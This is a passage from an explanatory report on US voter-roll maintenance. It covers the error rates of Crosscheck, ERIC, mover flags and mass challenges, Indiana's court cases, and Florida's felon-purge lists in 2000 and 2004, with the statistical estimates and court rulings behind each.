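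They then estimated how many of the pairs were coincidences. For every combination of first name, last name and birth year, let n be the number of voters, m the number of pairs with the same birthday, and s the probability that two different people in the group share a birthday. The estimated number of double voters is

(m − s × n(n − 1) ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − s)

A group of 200 voters with the same name and birth year contains 19,900 pairs. If birthdays are spread evenly, the probability s that two of these voters share a birthday is 1/365, so about 54.5 pairs should match by chance. If 60 pairs match, that leaves about 5.5 double voters. But if the name is more popular in some months and s is 1/350, about 57 pairs should match by chance, which leaves only about three double voters. The researchers therefore estimated s from the days of the week on which people are born and from each first name's seasonal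 pattern in other years. The estimate for a single group is noisy, but the total over all groups is much steadier. In tests on 100 artificial voter files with a known number of double votes, the method's estimates were close to the true number.

The total for the cleaned file was 21,724 double votes. The researchers had dropped 19.3% of all votes, and a double vote stays in the file only if both of its records do, so they multiplied by 1.53 to get 33,346 double votes among 129 million votes, or about one in 4,000. In the January 2017 draft of *One Person, One Vote*, the same kind of calculation on the uncleaned file gave about 380,000, more than ten times as many.

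Even one in 4,000 is probably too high, because the estimate treats every record of a vote as correct. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in both Carolinas in 2004 because his mother had signed on the line for his old registration in the South Carolina poll book, the list voters sign at the polling place. The researchers estimated that about 1.6 million voters in the cleaned file also had an unused registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked votes in 1.3% of cases, these unused registrations would produce nearly all of the apparent double votes.

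To find out how common such mistakes are, the researchers compared poll books from the 2010 election in 47 randomly chosen Philadelphia precincts with the electronic file. Of the registrations with no vote in the poll book, 1% had a vote in the file. If the whole country had that error rate, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000. Philadelphia's error rate may be higher or lower than average, and the audit could not detect mistakes in the poll books themselves, such as the one that affected Jeter. But the audit shows that clerical error could account for most of the apparent double votes.

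### What a purge would have done in Iowa

The national file has no Social Security numbers, so it cannot be used to tell which pairs of records belong to one person, but the Crosscheck lists can be for some pairs. The researchers asked every participating state for its 2012 list, and only Iowa could supply one showing whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers were present and whether they matched. Two strangers with the same name and birth date have a 1 in 10,000 chance of also sharing those digits, so a match almost always means that both records belong to the same person.

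| Iowa's Crosscheck list | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on the list | 100,140 | 139,333 |
| Pairs with digits on both records | 34,900 | 48,955 |
| Pairs whose digits agreed | 25,987 | 34,189 |
| – both registrations have a vote | 7 | 9 |
| – only the older registration has a vote | 2,542 | 2,018 |
| – only the newer one has a vote, or the dates are unclear | 9,430 | 8,613 |
| – neither registration has a vote | 14,008 | 23,549 |

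If officials had cancelled the older registration whenever the digits matched, in 2012 they would have prevented seven double votes and cancelled 2,542 registrations that people used to cast their only vote, or 363 for each double vote. In 2014 the ratio would have been 224 to one. *One Person, One Vote* gives the ratio as approximately 300 to one. The researchers call the votes cast with those registrations "impeded" because some people would have noticed the cancellation and registered again in time.

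The draft estimated that a purge would impede about 200 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented, based on 585 impeded votes and three double votes in 2012, and 660 and three in 2014. It counted a pair only if the middle names were consistent as well as the digits, and it left out states with poor birth-date data. The middle-name rule explains most of the difference from the revised figure for 2012. Without that rule, the draft's own tables give 1,633 impeded votes to five double votes, or 327 to one. Two Illinois senators quoted the revised figure in an October 2017 letter asking their state to leave the program (Miller, 2017, *Duckworth, Durbin demand state exit Crosscheck*). Because there are so few double votes, one more would change the ratio by dozens, so the data support nothing more precise than "hundreds to one." If double votes were ten times as common as in the Iowa list,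 a purge would still have impeded about 36 votes for each double vote it prevented.

Middle names also explain why the two versions seem to disagree about how accurate the program was. The draft treated pairs with the same digits but different middle names as different people, and concluded that most matches were not duplicates. The published article treats them as one person, which is more convincing because the digits are unlikely to match by chance. On that basis, about three-quarters of the 2012 pairs with known digits were real duplicates. The often-repeated claim that Crosscheck was wrong more than 99% of the time, which the ACLU of Kansas made in a press release, fits only the much smaller group of pairs in which both registrations had a vote. There were 1,483 such pairs with known digits, and in 1,476 of them (99.5%) the digits showed two different people.

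Precision of 75% is still poor for a list that might lead to people losing their registration, and officials could not tell correct matches from incorrect ones in the 65% of pairs where at least one record lacked the last four Social Security digits. If Iowa and its partners had cancelled the older registration in every pair with known digits, whether or not the digits matched, they would have cancelled registrations used to cast about 5,700 lawful votes in 2012, or roughly 800 for every double vote.

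The older registration is also often the one in use. Among the 2012 duplicates in which exactly one registration was used to vote, it was the older one in 21% of cases. One reason is that people move back. A voter might register in one state in 2012, move and register elsewhere in 2014, and return in 2016, when the first state reactivates the original entry with its 2012 date. Dates from different states may also not be comparable, because some states record when a person first registered and others record the latest change.

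### Registered in two states

Registering in two states is far more common than voting in both. In *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (2023), Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues examined 203 million registrations from October 2020 and estimated that 6.1 million people, 3.1% of voters, were registered in two states.

The researchers also subtracted coincidental matches. They measured how often two registrants in different states with the same name and birth year also shared a birthday, which would happen about 0.28% of the time by chance. When only two registrants in the country had a given name, 87.5% of the pairs shared a birthday, so nearly all of those matches were one person. The share was far lower for very common names, and the method counted only about 2.5% of such pairs as one person. Adding up the matches beyond those expected by chance gave an estimate of 5.1 million people registered in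 more than one state, which the researchers raised by a fifth to allow for nicknames, misspellings and changed surnames.

Most people on two voter rolls have simply moved, and being on both is not in itself a crime, though voting twice in the same election is. Dahl and colleagues found that double voting accounted for at most 0.034% of registrations in 2020, or about one in 3,000, which is the same order of magnitude as the 2012 estimate.

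They did find that leftover registrations influence where people vote. Using mobile phone numbers, they identified 591,000 people registered in two states. These people were more likely to vote in whichever state had the closer presidential race or automatically mailed out ballots. They estimated that about 317,000 votes in 2020 reflected a choice between states on these grounds. Some of these voters may have broken residence laws. Supporters of both parties did this, so the net effect was small, ranging from a Republican gain of about 5,000 votes in Texas to a Democratic gain of 700 in Nevada. Choosing between states in this way is a better argument for removing duplicate registrations than double voting is, although officials would still have to determine which of a voter's two registrations to cancel.

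### Leads, prosecutions and careless use

Kobach argued that the program cost states nothing and found offences that no state could detect alone. He reported that Kansas had referred 14 apparent double votes from the 2008 and 2010 elections to prosecutors. After Colorado's first year in the program, four people faced indictment for voting in both Colorado and Arizona, and officials referred six more cases to the FBI in 2012. Kobach told the Lawrence Journal-World that nearly all double registrations are unintentional. A list with many coincidental matches can be acceptable for finding possible offenders, because investigators compare signatures in the poll books before anyone faces a charge.

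The strongest later examples of suspected double voting came from ERIC, an interstate compact that matches on more data than Crosscheck. In *The Double Voting Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, von Spakovsky and Blair (2020) defended both programs and complained that New York and California belonged to neither. They cited nine suspected double voters whom Iowa referred to prosecutors after the 2018 election and 18 in Ohio, all found through ERIC. These cases support comparing rolls between states, but not matching on name and birth date alone.

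The sides in this dispute disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of error. Kobach has said that one case of fraud is too many, and a Democratic legislator opposing a voter identification law said the same about one disenfranchised voter. Neither position helps an election office decide how loose its matching rule should be.

Crosscheck's lists did the most damage when officials treated a match as proof. In December 2007, the voting rights group Project Vote warned Kansas against removing people based on a match alone, and the state later gave its counties new instructions, according to the group's *Kansas Secretary of State Issues New Instructions About Interestate Database Matching*. The 2017 draft of *One Person, One Vote* describes two later cases. In 2013, Virginia's elections board told local officials that the results were "extremely accurate" and wrongly said that every match included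 the last four Social Security digits. It also told them they could legally cancel a registration based on the list alone. In 2014, Ada County, Idaho, mistakenly revoked 765 registrations, including that of a school district superintendent, who found out when she tried to vote for a school bond.

The lists also misled the public. In 2014 *National Review* ran a headline reporting more than 35,000 incidents of double voting in North Carolina. That was the number of the state's vote records that matched a vote elsewhere on name and birth date, and the researchers thought it unlikely that more than a handful were double votes.

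### The leak and the shutdown

Crosscheck sent partial Social Security numbers to every state with a matching voter, although it did not use them to match. The numbers helped officials check the pairs, but any state that received a list could leak it. Florida officials exposed the partial numbers of 945 voters in files they released in response to an open records request, according to Hegeman, in *Interstate Crosscheck voter database program suspended in lawsuit settlement*. Florida left the program before the leak or soon after it, since the 2014 comparison did not include the state. Oregon also left, calling the data "unreliable", according to People For the American Way's *Florida & Oregon Drop Out Of Kris Kobach's Faulty Voter Roll Crosscheck*, which relayed a Miami Herald report.

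In 2017 a Department of Homeland Security audit found security weaknesses in the program, and Kansas stopped running the comparison. The ACLU of Kansas sued the following year on behalf of voters whose data had been exposed. The state's lawyers replied that people have no right to privacy in state voter data, according to ABA Journal's *Kansas AG argues no right to voter data privacy in federal court*.

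The two sides settled in December 2019. Kansas agreed not to restart Crosscheck until it had made every security upgrade the department recommended and adopted standard encryption. Member states would have to agree to be expelled if they disclosed data negligently, recklessly or deliberately. Kobach's successor, Scott Schwab, also agreed to issue an "acknowledgement of error" to the voters. *Kansas Voter Tracking System Championed By Former SOS Kris Kobach Is ‘Dead’* (Lowe, 2019) reported that the agreement effectively ended the program. The settlement dealt with data security and did not change the matching rule.

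### Indiana's removals without contact

The matching rule came before the courts in Indiana. Under the state's earlier procedure, a county official looked at each Crosscheck match and marked it approved, rejected or in need of research. If the official approved a match, the system mailed the voter the usual notice for suspected movers, which started a two-election wait before any cancellation. In 2017 the legislature passed Senate Enrolled Act 442, which removed the notice and the wait, so that approving a match cancelled the registration.

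The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020) describes how little information and guidance county officials had for judging matches. The law required them to decide whether the two records belonged to one person and whether the other state's registration was more recent. But the system did not show registration dates, and some officials assumed that Indiana's registration was the older one, which meant cancelling it. They had no written guidance on checking a match. The two state officials in charge sometimes gave counties conflicting advice, and some counties approved every match they received.

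In *Defendants Opposition to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), Indiana defended its procedure partly by pointing to a score that it applied before passing a match to a county. Matches earned points for agreement on further details, and only those with at least 75 points went forward. This answers part of the criticism, since it would stop many matches between different people, but it does not protect a voter who still uses the older of two registrations.

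The state also argued that registering elsewhere amounted to a written request to leave Indiana's roll. Judge Pratt rejected this, writing that "a voter's act of registering to vote is simply that", as The Indiana Lawyer's *Court sees ‘high likelihood’ that Indiana’s voting law violates federal act* reported. She blocked the law in June 2018 because it conflicted with the NVRA's requirement to hear from voters or notify them before removing them. A federal appeals court agreed in August 2019, finding that Indiana had equated double registration with double voting, according to Justia's *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019).

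Indiana then left Crosscheck and set up its own exchange, the Indiana Data Enhancement Association. The exchange still matched voters on name and birth date and kept the 75-point threshold, with a full Social Security number worth 40 points and the last four digits worth 10 (Indiana Code, *Indiana § 3-7-38.2-5.5*). Under the new law, counties again had to decide whether the voter had authorised the cancellation, but they could do so without hearing from the voter. In 2021 the appeals court blocked that as well, calling the new system functionally identical to Crosscheck (Justia, *Common Cause Indiana v. Sullivan*, 2021). It upheld one part of the law, which allows Indiana to act on signed cancellation forms that other states forward (The Indiana Lawyer, *7th Circuit blocks IDEA program for removing voters from state rolls*).

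## Finding voters who have moved

Many of Interstate Crosscheck's mistakes came from matching records that belonged to different people. A search for movers can also produce mistakes when every match is correct, because a record shows only where someone lived or collected their mail on the day they filled in a form. American election offices have no central register of current addresses to check it against.

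### Signs of a move

In the 2024 federal survey, 47 states reported using returned official mail to identify possible movers, 37 the Postal Service's change-of-address list, 36 driver's licence records and 24 a failure to vote. The tally comes from a conference draft by Swift and Loving (2026), *The Inaccuracy of the Supplemental Process in Identifying Movers*. Both work for VoteShield, a project of the nonprofit Protect Democracy that tracks changes in public voter files.

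The postal list contains no birth dates, so an office can compare only names and addresses. When a father moves, a son with the same name may appear to have moved too. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, adds in *Attacks on Voter Rolls and How to Protect Them* (2024) that someone leaving home alone may tick "family" on the form by mistake, which reports the whole household as having moved.

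Licence records do contain birth dates, but the address on them may not be the voter's home. When Wisconsin's elections commission reviewed its errors, it found voters who had registered a vehicle at a business, a holiday home or a child's college address. Others had not moved, but the two files spelled their street differently.

Returned mail is better evidence of a move, though mail is less likely to reach people in large households or blocks of flats. Some states also treat not replying to official forms as a sign. In Massachusetts, voters can be put on the inactive list if their household doesn't return its annual census form, according to *What Happens When a Voter Moves?* (Alcorn, 2026). Not voting is the weakest sign, since people also stay home because they are ill, forget or dislike the candidates. Most states that use it look for two or four years without a vote.

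### How ERIC matches records

The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) compares several of these sources at once. Seven states, four of them led by Republicans, set it up in 2012, and its members govern and pay for it.

Each member sends ERIC its voter roll and licence records at least every 60 days. ERIC requires the name, address, birth date, licence or state ID number, last four Social Security digits and date of last activity, wherever the state has them. Members add phone numbers and email addresses when they can.

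Before sending the files, the state scrambles the birth dates, licence numbers and Social Security digits with a keyed hash, a calculation that always turns the same value into the same string of random-looking characters. ERIC can therefore see that two records have the same birth date without receiving the date itself. The hash needs a secret key because there are only 10,000 possible sets of four Social Security digits, and without a key, anyone who obtained the file could scramble them all and look up the matches. ERIC scrambles the values again on arrival. Crosscheck, by contrast, sent member states partial Social Security numbers that anyone could read.

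Scrambling dates makes it harder to allow for typing errors, because a date with one wrong digit normally produces an unrelated string. ERIC's *Technology and Security Overview* (2018) lists "fuzzy date matching" among its tools but doesn't explain how it works on scrambled dates.

Senzing's matching software can use a third record to connect two others. This could have identified Catherine Hill, the voter in the invented town who died under a married name that wasn't on the roll. If she had renewed her driver's licence after the wedding and kept the same licence number, the licence record would match her registration by licence number and her death record by name and birth date. Crosscheck had no licence data, and its rule required identical names.

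ERIC produces four reports for cleaning the roll. They list voters who appear to have moved to another member state, moved within the state, registered twice in the state, or died. Members can also ask for a postal change-of-address report, a list of people who may have voted twice, and a list of licence holders who aren't registered. ERIC's members, unlike Crosscheck's, must try within 90 days to contact at least 95% of the voters whose records look out of date, according to ERIC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

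ERIC is better designed than Crosscheck, but outsiders have struggled to measure its accuracy. Its membership agreement bars states from disclosing the lists of suspected movers without a court order, partly because federal law protects licence data.

### The Wisconsin poll books

An unusual decision in Wisconsin let researchers check the accuracy of mover flags. In October 2017, ERIC flagged 341,855 of the state's voters as possible movers. The state mailed each of them a postcard, and 6,153 replied that they still lived at the same address. Wisconsin is exempt from the NVRA, so it could take the other 335,702 off the roll without a waiting period. Some of them then turned up to vote in the February 2018 primary. The elections commission restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data, and put the remaining suspected movers in separate poll books for that year's later elections.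 Anyone listed there who still lived at the old address could sign the book and vote.

Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, used Wisconsin's poll books, which are public records. They requested copies from the 20 largest municipalities and a random sample of the others, read the voter numbers from scans, and looked up 60,145 people in the state's voter file before and after the elections. They estimated that, statewide, 9,015 of the 259,650 people in the books had voted at the address ERIC had flagged as out of date. About 730 more had voted at the flagged address under a new registration number, bringing the share to about 4%.

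The true error rate must be higher, because someone who stayed but didn't vote looks the same in the data as someone who moved. Among suspected movers who did vote in Wisconsin that year, about 9% voted at the flagged address. Huber and colleagues regard this as a likely upper limit, since votes at a new address are harder to trace. Neither percentage includes people who answered the postcard or whose registrations the commission restored. Adding them gives about 28,000 apparently mistaken flags, or 8% of the original 341,855. Fewer than a quarter of those 28,000 voters had returned the postcard, so the postcard did little to correct the list.

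The mistakes were more common among minority voters than white voters. The voter file doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from each person's surname and neighbourhood. About 6.5% of minority voters in the books had voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white voters. The gap was widest for Black voters, smaller for Hispanic voters and absent for Asian voters. Higher turnout doesn't explain the gap for Black and Hispanic voters, which remained when the researchers looked only at people who had voted. Comparing voters within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third.

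Huber and colleagues had expected blocks of flats and shared households to account for much of the difference, but people living in them were slightly less likely to vote at a flagged address. They now suspect frequent moves, because software can treat an older record as the latest when someone has moved away and back. They had no data on past moves to test this.

Wisconsin may have had more errors than other ERIC members because its licence agency did not offer voter registration, and drivers there had less reason to connect the two records. Huber and colleagues also stress that most of the flagged people had moved. They don't advise states to abandon ERIC, but want officials to treat its lists as evidence that someone *might* have moved.

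### Treating a missed election as a move

In *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to send notices to people who hadn't voted, and 19 states now have some version of the practice. Swift and Loving tested it by extending the Wisconsin method to 18 states. Between 2017 and 2024, those states marked more than 35.5 million registrations as inactive, the status given to suspected movers during the waiting period. Swift and Loving counted an inactive marking as a mistake if the voter later returned to active status at the same address, and as correct if the voter gave a new address or the election office eventually removed the registration.

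| Is not voting a reason to send a notice? | Active again at the same address | Active again at a new address | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 9.8% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Optional | 12.0% | 27.9% | 57.8% |
| Mandatory | 16.9% | 18.8% | 60.3% |

These are county averages for registrations marked inactive in 2021–22, and the rest stayed inactive. Ohio had the highest share of known mistakes, 23%, and Virginia the lowest, 5.5%. The method probably understates the errors, especially in the mandatory states. It counts a flag as correct if the voter stays at the same address, ignores the card and sits out two more elections, and habitual non-voters are most likely to do that.

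Iowa made the practice mandatory in spring 2021. Among inactive voters who had missed the previous election, the share who became active again at the same address rose from about 5% in the year before the change to nearly 45% in the latest election cycle. Among those who had voted, whom the new rule should not affect, the share never exceeded 20%. It rose similarly among Ohio's non-voters after 2020, but did not increase significantly in the comparison states without a mandatory rule. This is good evidence against the practice, although Iowa also left ERIC during the period, which may explain part of its later rise.

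Swift and Loving then used a statistical model to separate the effects of ERIC membership and the mandatory rule, adjusting for differences such as age, race and the share of renters. At the same overall rate of inactivation, states with the rule but without ERIC correctly identified 2.3 fewer movers per 100 names on the roll than states with neither. That is a large shortfall, since the average was about five per 100. States with both did about as well as states with neither, so ERIC's data may offset the rule's harm. The evidence for this is thin, because only ten of the 68 combinations of state and election cycle in the data had the rule without ERIC, and only ten had both.

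Voters still on a removal list at the end of the waiting period are less likely to reappear. In *Measuring Mistakes*, Sweeney and Visnaw followed 158,857 registrations that Ohio scheduled for removal in 2024. By election day, between 1% and 1.5% were back on the roll under the same name and address, though the figure reached 6.3% in Trumbull County. The Ohio and Wisconsin figures measure different things, although Sweeney and Visnaw compare Ohio's rate favourably with Wisconsin's 4%. Ohio's list consisted largely of people who had been inactive for at least four years, few of whom were likely to come forward within five months whether or not they had moved. An earlier Ohio list was much worse. In 2019 the state published 235,000 names it planned to remove, an outside analyst found errors, and officials acknowledged that about 20% of the names did not belong there.

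### The states that left ERIC

Nine Republican-led states have left ERIC since 2022. The Brennan Center traces the campaign against it to the far-right website Gateway Pundit, which falsely portrayed it as a front for liberal interests. Missouri, Florida and West Virginia left on the same day in March 2023. Departing states cited reasons including privacy concerns, a partisan non-voting board member, and too little attention to fraud, according to *What Is the Voter Roll Organization ERIC?* from Democracy Docket, a site that supports Democratic voting lawsuits.

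ERIC also tries to register new voters. Its members must write to eligible but unregistered residents at least every two years, which Donald Trump said "pumps the rolls" for Democrats. In the studies that Huber and colleagues cite, the mailings raised registration among recipients by one or two percentage points. The mailing lists contain no party or racial data. In *Maintaining Accurate Voter Registration Rolls*, the Heritage Foundation urged ERIC to reform and said states might otherwise have to build an alternative, despite the difficulty and expense.

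Each departure also reduces the number of moves the remaining members can detect, because ERIC can identify a move between states only if both belong. It could compare 496 pairs of members with 31 states and Washington, D.C., but only 231 with 21 states and Washington. ERIC found 3.49 million apparent moves between members in 2021 and 641,792 in 2025. Departures are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the totals also depend on how often members request reports.

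By December 2023, internal documents showed that the states that had left ERIC were struggling to replace it piece by piece (Route Fifty, *Documents show Republican-led states struggling to clean voter rolls after leaving ERIC*, 2023). The largest replacement is the Alabama Voter Integrity Database (AVID), which has eleven member states, six of them former ERIC members. In *The Challenges of Voter List Maintenance After a State Leaves ERIC*, Manion and Kimball (2026) write that AVID is free, generally sets no schedule for sharing rolls and provides no technical staff to help with matching. They liken it to Crosscheck, but they give no figures for AVID's matches or errors, so the comparison is based on its design. Georgia, Kentucky and Virginia belong to both ERIC and AVID and could test them against each other.

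Manion and Kimball also interviewed 17 election officials in six states. None of the local officials had taken part in the decision to leave, and most had learned of it from the press. They disagreed on whether their rolls had become less accurate, but consistently said that maintaining them now took more staff time, especially finding people who had moved to another state. Everyone who gave an opinion wanted to rejoin, which Virginia has done.

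ERIC now faces federal pressure too. Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin questioned nonprofits' access to private voter data (Quinton, 2026, *Mullin Requests a DOJ Probe Into Voting Systems*). Weeks later, Georgia's election board asked the Justice Department to investigate ERIC (Rice, 2026, *Georgia’s GOP-controlled election board wants DOJ to investigate nonpartisan voter roll maintenance*).

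### Mass challenges

Most states let private citizens challenge another person's registration, and officials must then review it. Challenges were originally meant for people to report what they knew about their own neighbourhood, but software now lets one person challenge thousands of strangers.

The Brennan Center describes one such tool, EagleAI, which compares voter rolls with the postal list, business records, property tax records and material collected from the web. It fills in the state's challenge form and can store completed forms until the last day for filing, when officials have the least time to check them. Where the law requires a challenger to live in the same area as the voter, EagleAI's promoters have enlisted local people to submit challenges that others compiled. The tool appears to use a published copy of the voter rolls that soon goes out of date and often lacks birth dates,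 which makes false matches more likely.

EagleAI's promoters also offer it to the offices that receive the challenges. Columbia County, Georgia, bought licences even though state officials had advised that the software would not improve rolls the county already updated with ERIC's reports. The county said it would use EagleAI only to pick out registrations for review.

The Brennan Center doesn't count how many challenges people have filed with EagleAI or how many officials have upheld. Its closest figure comes from a sales pitch to officials with "15,000 challenges on a spreadsheet". Its case against the software therefore rests on how the tool works and what its promoters have said, and the share of EagleAI's challenges that are wrong is still unknown. A successful challenge does not exempt a county from the NVRA's notice and waiting period for suspected movers.

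### Commercial address data

Some supporters of stricter cleaning also consider mass challenges a poor method. *Finish the Fight*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, proposes that election offices instead buy address data from credit bureaus and similar companies. Its main argument is that these companies learn of moves sooner. The postal list depends on people choosing to report a new address, while companies that lend money or check identities update their address records all the time.

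In one trial the institute cites, Orange County, California, compared its roll with data from the credit bureau Experian over eight years, found 401,000 conflicting addresses and wrote to those voters. More than 74,000 confirmed that they had moved. In a federal pilot the institute describes, jurisdictions that submitted at least a tenth of their roll found newer addresses for 7% to 22% of voters, compared with 2% to 7% from the postal list.

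Commercial data finds more possible moves, but these figures don't show how many are real. Only 18% of Orange County's conflicts led to a confirmed move. The rest could involve voters who moved but ignored the postcard, or who never moved. The pilot's upper figure of 22% is more than twice the estimated national share, about 10%, of voters who aren't registered at their current address. Unless the pilot's voters were unusually mobile, many of the newer addresses were probably wrong or belonged to second homes.

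Alcorn explains that under Justice Department guidance, an office can send a confirmation card based on information from a third party but can't immediately cancel a registration on that basis. Indiana and Tennessee expressly allow offices to use commercial data to identify movers. Sending cards based on this data can help an office find people whom the postal list misses, but it also sends more cards to voters who haven't moved.

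An office can also use address data to update a voter's registration instead of removing the voter. Morse, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Voter Registration Research*, consider automatic transfers based on the postal list a promising policy. In the invented town, an automatic transfer would have moved Tom Reed's registration to his daughter's house for the winter if she lived in the same state. He would have had to change it back in the spring, but he would have stayed registered.

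## Felon lists and exact-match rules

Officials in Florida and Georgia made opposite choices about how closely two records must match. Before the 2000 presidential election, Florida chose a loose rule to catch as many people with felony convictions as possible, and the software flagged thousands of eligible voters whose records were only similar. Georgia later required a new voter's details to match a licence or Social Security record exactly, and held up tens of thousands of applications, sometimes over a single letter or hyphen.

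### Florida's loose rule in 2000

Florida permanently barred anyone convicted of a felony from voting unless the governor and cabinet restored that right. In Miami's 1997 mayoral election, some of these people voted anyway, and ballots were cast in the names of dead people. The legislature then required the state to hire a private company to search the voter roll. The company, Database Technologies (DBT), compared Florida's voters with conviction records from Florida and ten other states, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*.

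DBT's program compared first names, surnames and birth dates. It required only a 90% match on surnames, accepted nicknames, and allowed first and middle names in either order, so Deborah Ann matched Ann Deborah. The Los Angeles Times' *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls* gave the threshold as 80%. No published rule allowed approximate birth dates, but the program apparently did not always require birth dates to agree. Willie D. Whiting, a Tallahassee clergyman, learned at his polling place that he had lost his registration because of a conviction belonging to Willie J. Whiting, who was born two days after him. Poll workers let him vote after he threatened to call a lawyer.

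A DBT vice president told county officials in June 2000 that the program also used race and sex. He later testified that his statement was a mistake, and the Florida Department of State's *Audit of the Division of Elections Central Voter Database* (2004) confirms that DBT left race out because agencies recorded it inconsistently. Matching on race would have prevented some errors, such as the listing of Michael Jones, a white 19-year-old from near Tampa whom the program linked to a Black man of the same name with an Ohio conviction.

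DBT blamed the state for the loose rule. Its vice president testified that the company had recommended exact matches on first and middle names, and that county election supervisors had also asked for matches to be as exact as possible. DBT had an obvious motive to say this, but emails from the time support its account. In March 1999 Emmett Mitchell, a lawyer for the state's elections division, wrote that "we want to capture more names that possibly aren't matches" and leave the final decision to the counties. DBT's project manager warned him that this could produce false matches.

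The state therefore relied on 67 county supervisors to catch the errors. Some wrote to voters asking for help correcting the list, while others told voters they would lose their registration unless they proved they were eligible. Twenty counties ignored the list, according to the PolitiFact fact-check *Bill Nelson compares Rick Scott's voter purge with a 2000 attempt* (Sanders, 2012).

DBT's list of April 2000 named 65,776 people as felons. The next month the company found that it had wrongly included about 8,000 names by treating Texans with misdemeanours as felons. The corrected list had 173,127 names, with 57,746 listed as felons and the rest as possible duplicates or dead voters. Elsewhere the commission gives a figure of 42,322 possible felons and does not explain the difference.

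### How many names were wrong

DBT reported that its work was 99.9% accurate after its staff checked 6,760 records by hand and found five errors. By the commission's account, the test measured how often the program failed to identify ineligible voters. It did not measure false matches, which put eligible voters at risk of removal.

Of the 5,762 people on Miami-Dade County's June 1999 list, 327 appealed successfully, and officials later identified another 485 who had regained their rights or should never have been listed. At least 14.1% of the list was therefore wrong. The true share was probably higher, because people who never opened the letter would not have appealed. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights applied the 14.1% figure to the whole state's list, although it came from one county. *Databases, Felons, and Voting* (Stuart 2002) estimated that probably more than 25% of the names on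 the 2000 list were errors.

Florida later repeated the matching on its 1999 and 2000 lists under stricter rules, as it had agreed to do when it settled a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The state skipped people who were still registered and counted those on both lists once, which left 36,979 people to recheck on the felon lists. Of these, 11,714, or 32%, failed the stricter rules. That is not an exact count of false matches, because strict rules also reject some correct ones. By July 2004 the counties had restored 1,129 of these voters, nearly all of them in two counties. Of the 65 counties that received the results, 19 had not replied. Voice Media Group's *Felon Follies* reports that a separate rerun by the contractor, which required complete Social Security numbers, cut 94,282 names to 2,563. Florida did not routinely collect those numbers from voters, so the 97% drop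 is not an error rate for the list.

More accurate matching would not have prevented some errors, because the entries identified the right person but wrongly treated them as ineligible. Florida told people convicted in states that automatically restore voting rights to apply for clemency in Florida, although two Florida appeal courts had ruled that newcomers kept the rights they had on arrival. State auditors found 2,883 people with such convictions on the 2000 list. Half were still registered in Florida. Of the rest, 655 had regained their rights, according to the states that convicted them.

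The errors affected Black voters most. Black residents made up more than 65% of Miami-Dade's list but only 20.4% of its population, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported. Even if the program had been equally accurate for everyone it listed, a Black resident would have been about seven times as likely as any other resident to be listed by mistake. In 2001 the commission found that the list and the burden it placed on voters had denied "countless" African Americans the vote. Two commissioners, Thernstrom and Redenbaugh, dissented, writing in *The Florida Election Report* (2001) that the commission's conclusions had little basis in fact and relied on a deeply flawed statistical analysis. However, the commission's most elaborate statistics concerned rejected ballots, and it based its case against the felon list on county records and testimony.

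### The list and the 2000 result

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Sanders reports that the *Palm Beach Post* counted at least 1,100 eligible voters whom counties had wrongly removed. If 60% of them had voted, Al Gore would have needed about 91% of their votes to overtake Bush. If the counties had wrongly removed 5,000 people, he would have needed only 59% at the same turnout.

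Black voters in Florida favoured Gore by more than nine to one, so both figures are possible. But 996 of the *Post*'s 1,100 had convictions in other states, and nobody knows how many of them would have voted or for whom. The counties that ignored the list left some ineligible people on the roll, some of whom may have voted. The purge could have changed the result, but the surviving records aren't enough to show whether it did. The *Los Angeles Times* found no evidence of an illegal conspiracy to keep Black people from voting.

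### The 2004 list and Hispanic voters

Florida repealed the 1998 law and had the consulting firm Accenture build a new database. About a week before the 2002 deadline, the director of the elections division decided the database's matching was too loose. He required surnames and birth dates to be identical, and rejected any match in which the race, sex or Social Security number on the two records conflicted.

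The felon search started in May 2004 and flagged 47,763 voters. Only 61 were Hispanic, although Hispanic voters made up 8% of the voter records. Florida's registration form listed Hispanic as a race, but the state police used FBI categories, which counted people of Spanish-speaking origin as white. When a Hispanic voter had a conviction, the program treated "Hispanic" and "white" as a conflict and dropped the match, even if every other detail agreed.

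Several lawyers had seen the race rule. The NAACP settlement specified that Hispanic would not match white or Black, and the Justice Department approved it in 2003. The rule made voters with convictions far more likely to be flagged if they were Black than if they were Hispanic, but the Florida Department of State's auditors found no evidence that officials foresaw or intended this. The rule did not mainly protect Republicans, although it looked partisan because 59% of the flagged voters were Democrats and more of Florida's Hispanic voters were Republicans than Democrats. When the auditors turned the rule off, the program found 5,728 more felon matches. Half of them were Hispanic voters whom the police had recorded as white, and of these, 40% were Democrats and 28% were Republicans.

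The strict rules did not prevent wrongful flags either. A judge opened the list to the public, according to a news story reposted by VotersUnite. The *Miami Herald* then found about 2,100 people on it who had received clemency, the ACLU reported. Old paperwork probably explains some of these cases. The clemency office's database at first could not accept a record without a birth date, and the office's index cards from before 1977 did not include one. Staff entered about 5,100 of the old records only in July 2004, the month the state abandoned the felon search.

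### Checking new registrations

The Help America Vote Act requires states to check new voters' details. If an applicant has a driver's licence, the state compares the application with its licence file. Otherwise it sends the applicant's name, birth date and last four Social Security digits to the Social Security Administration. The agency's program looks for records with the same digits and similar names and dates, then requires an exact match on full first name, surname and birth date.

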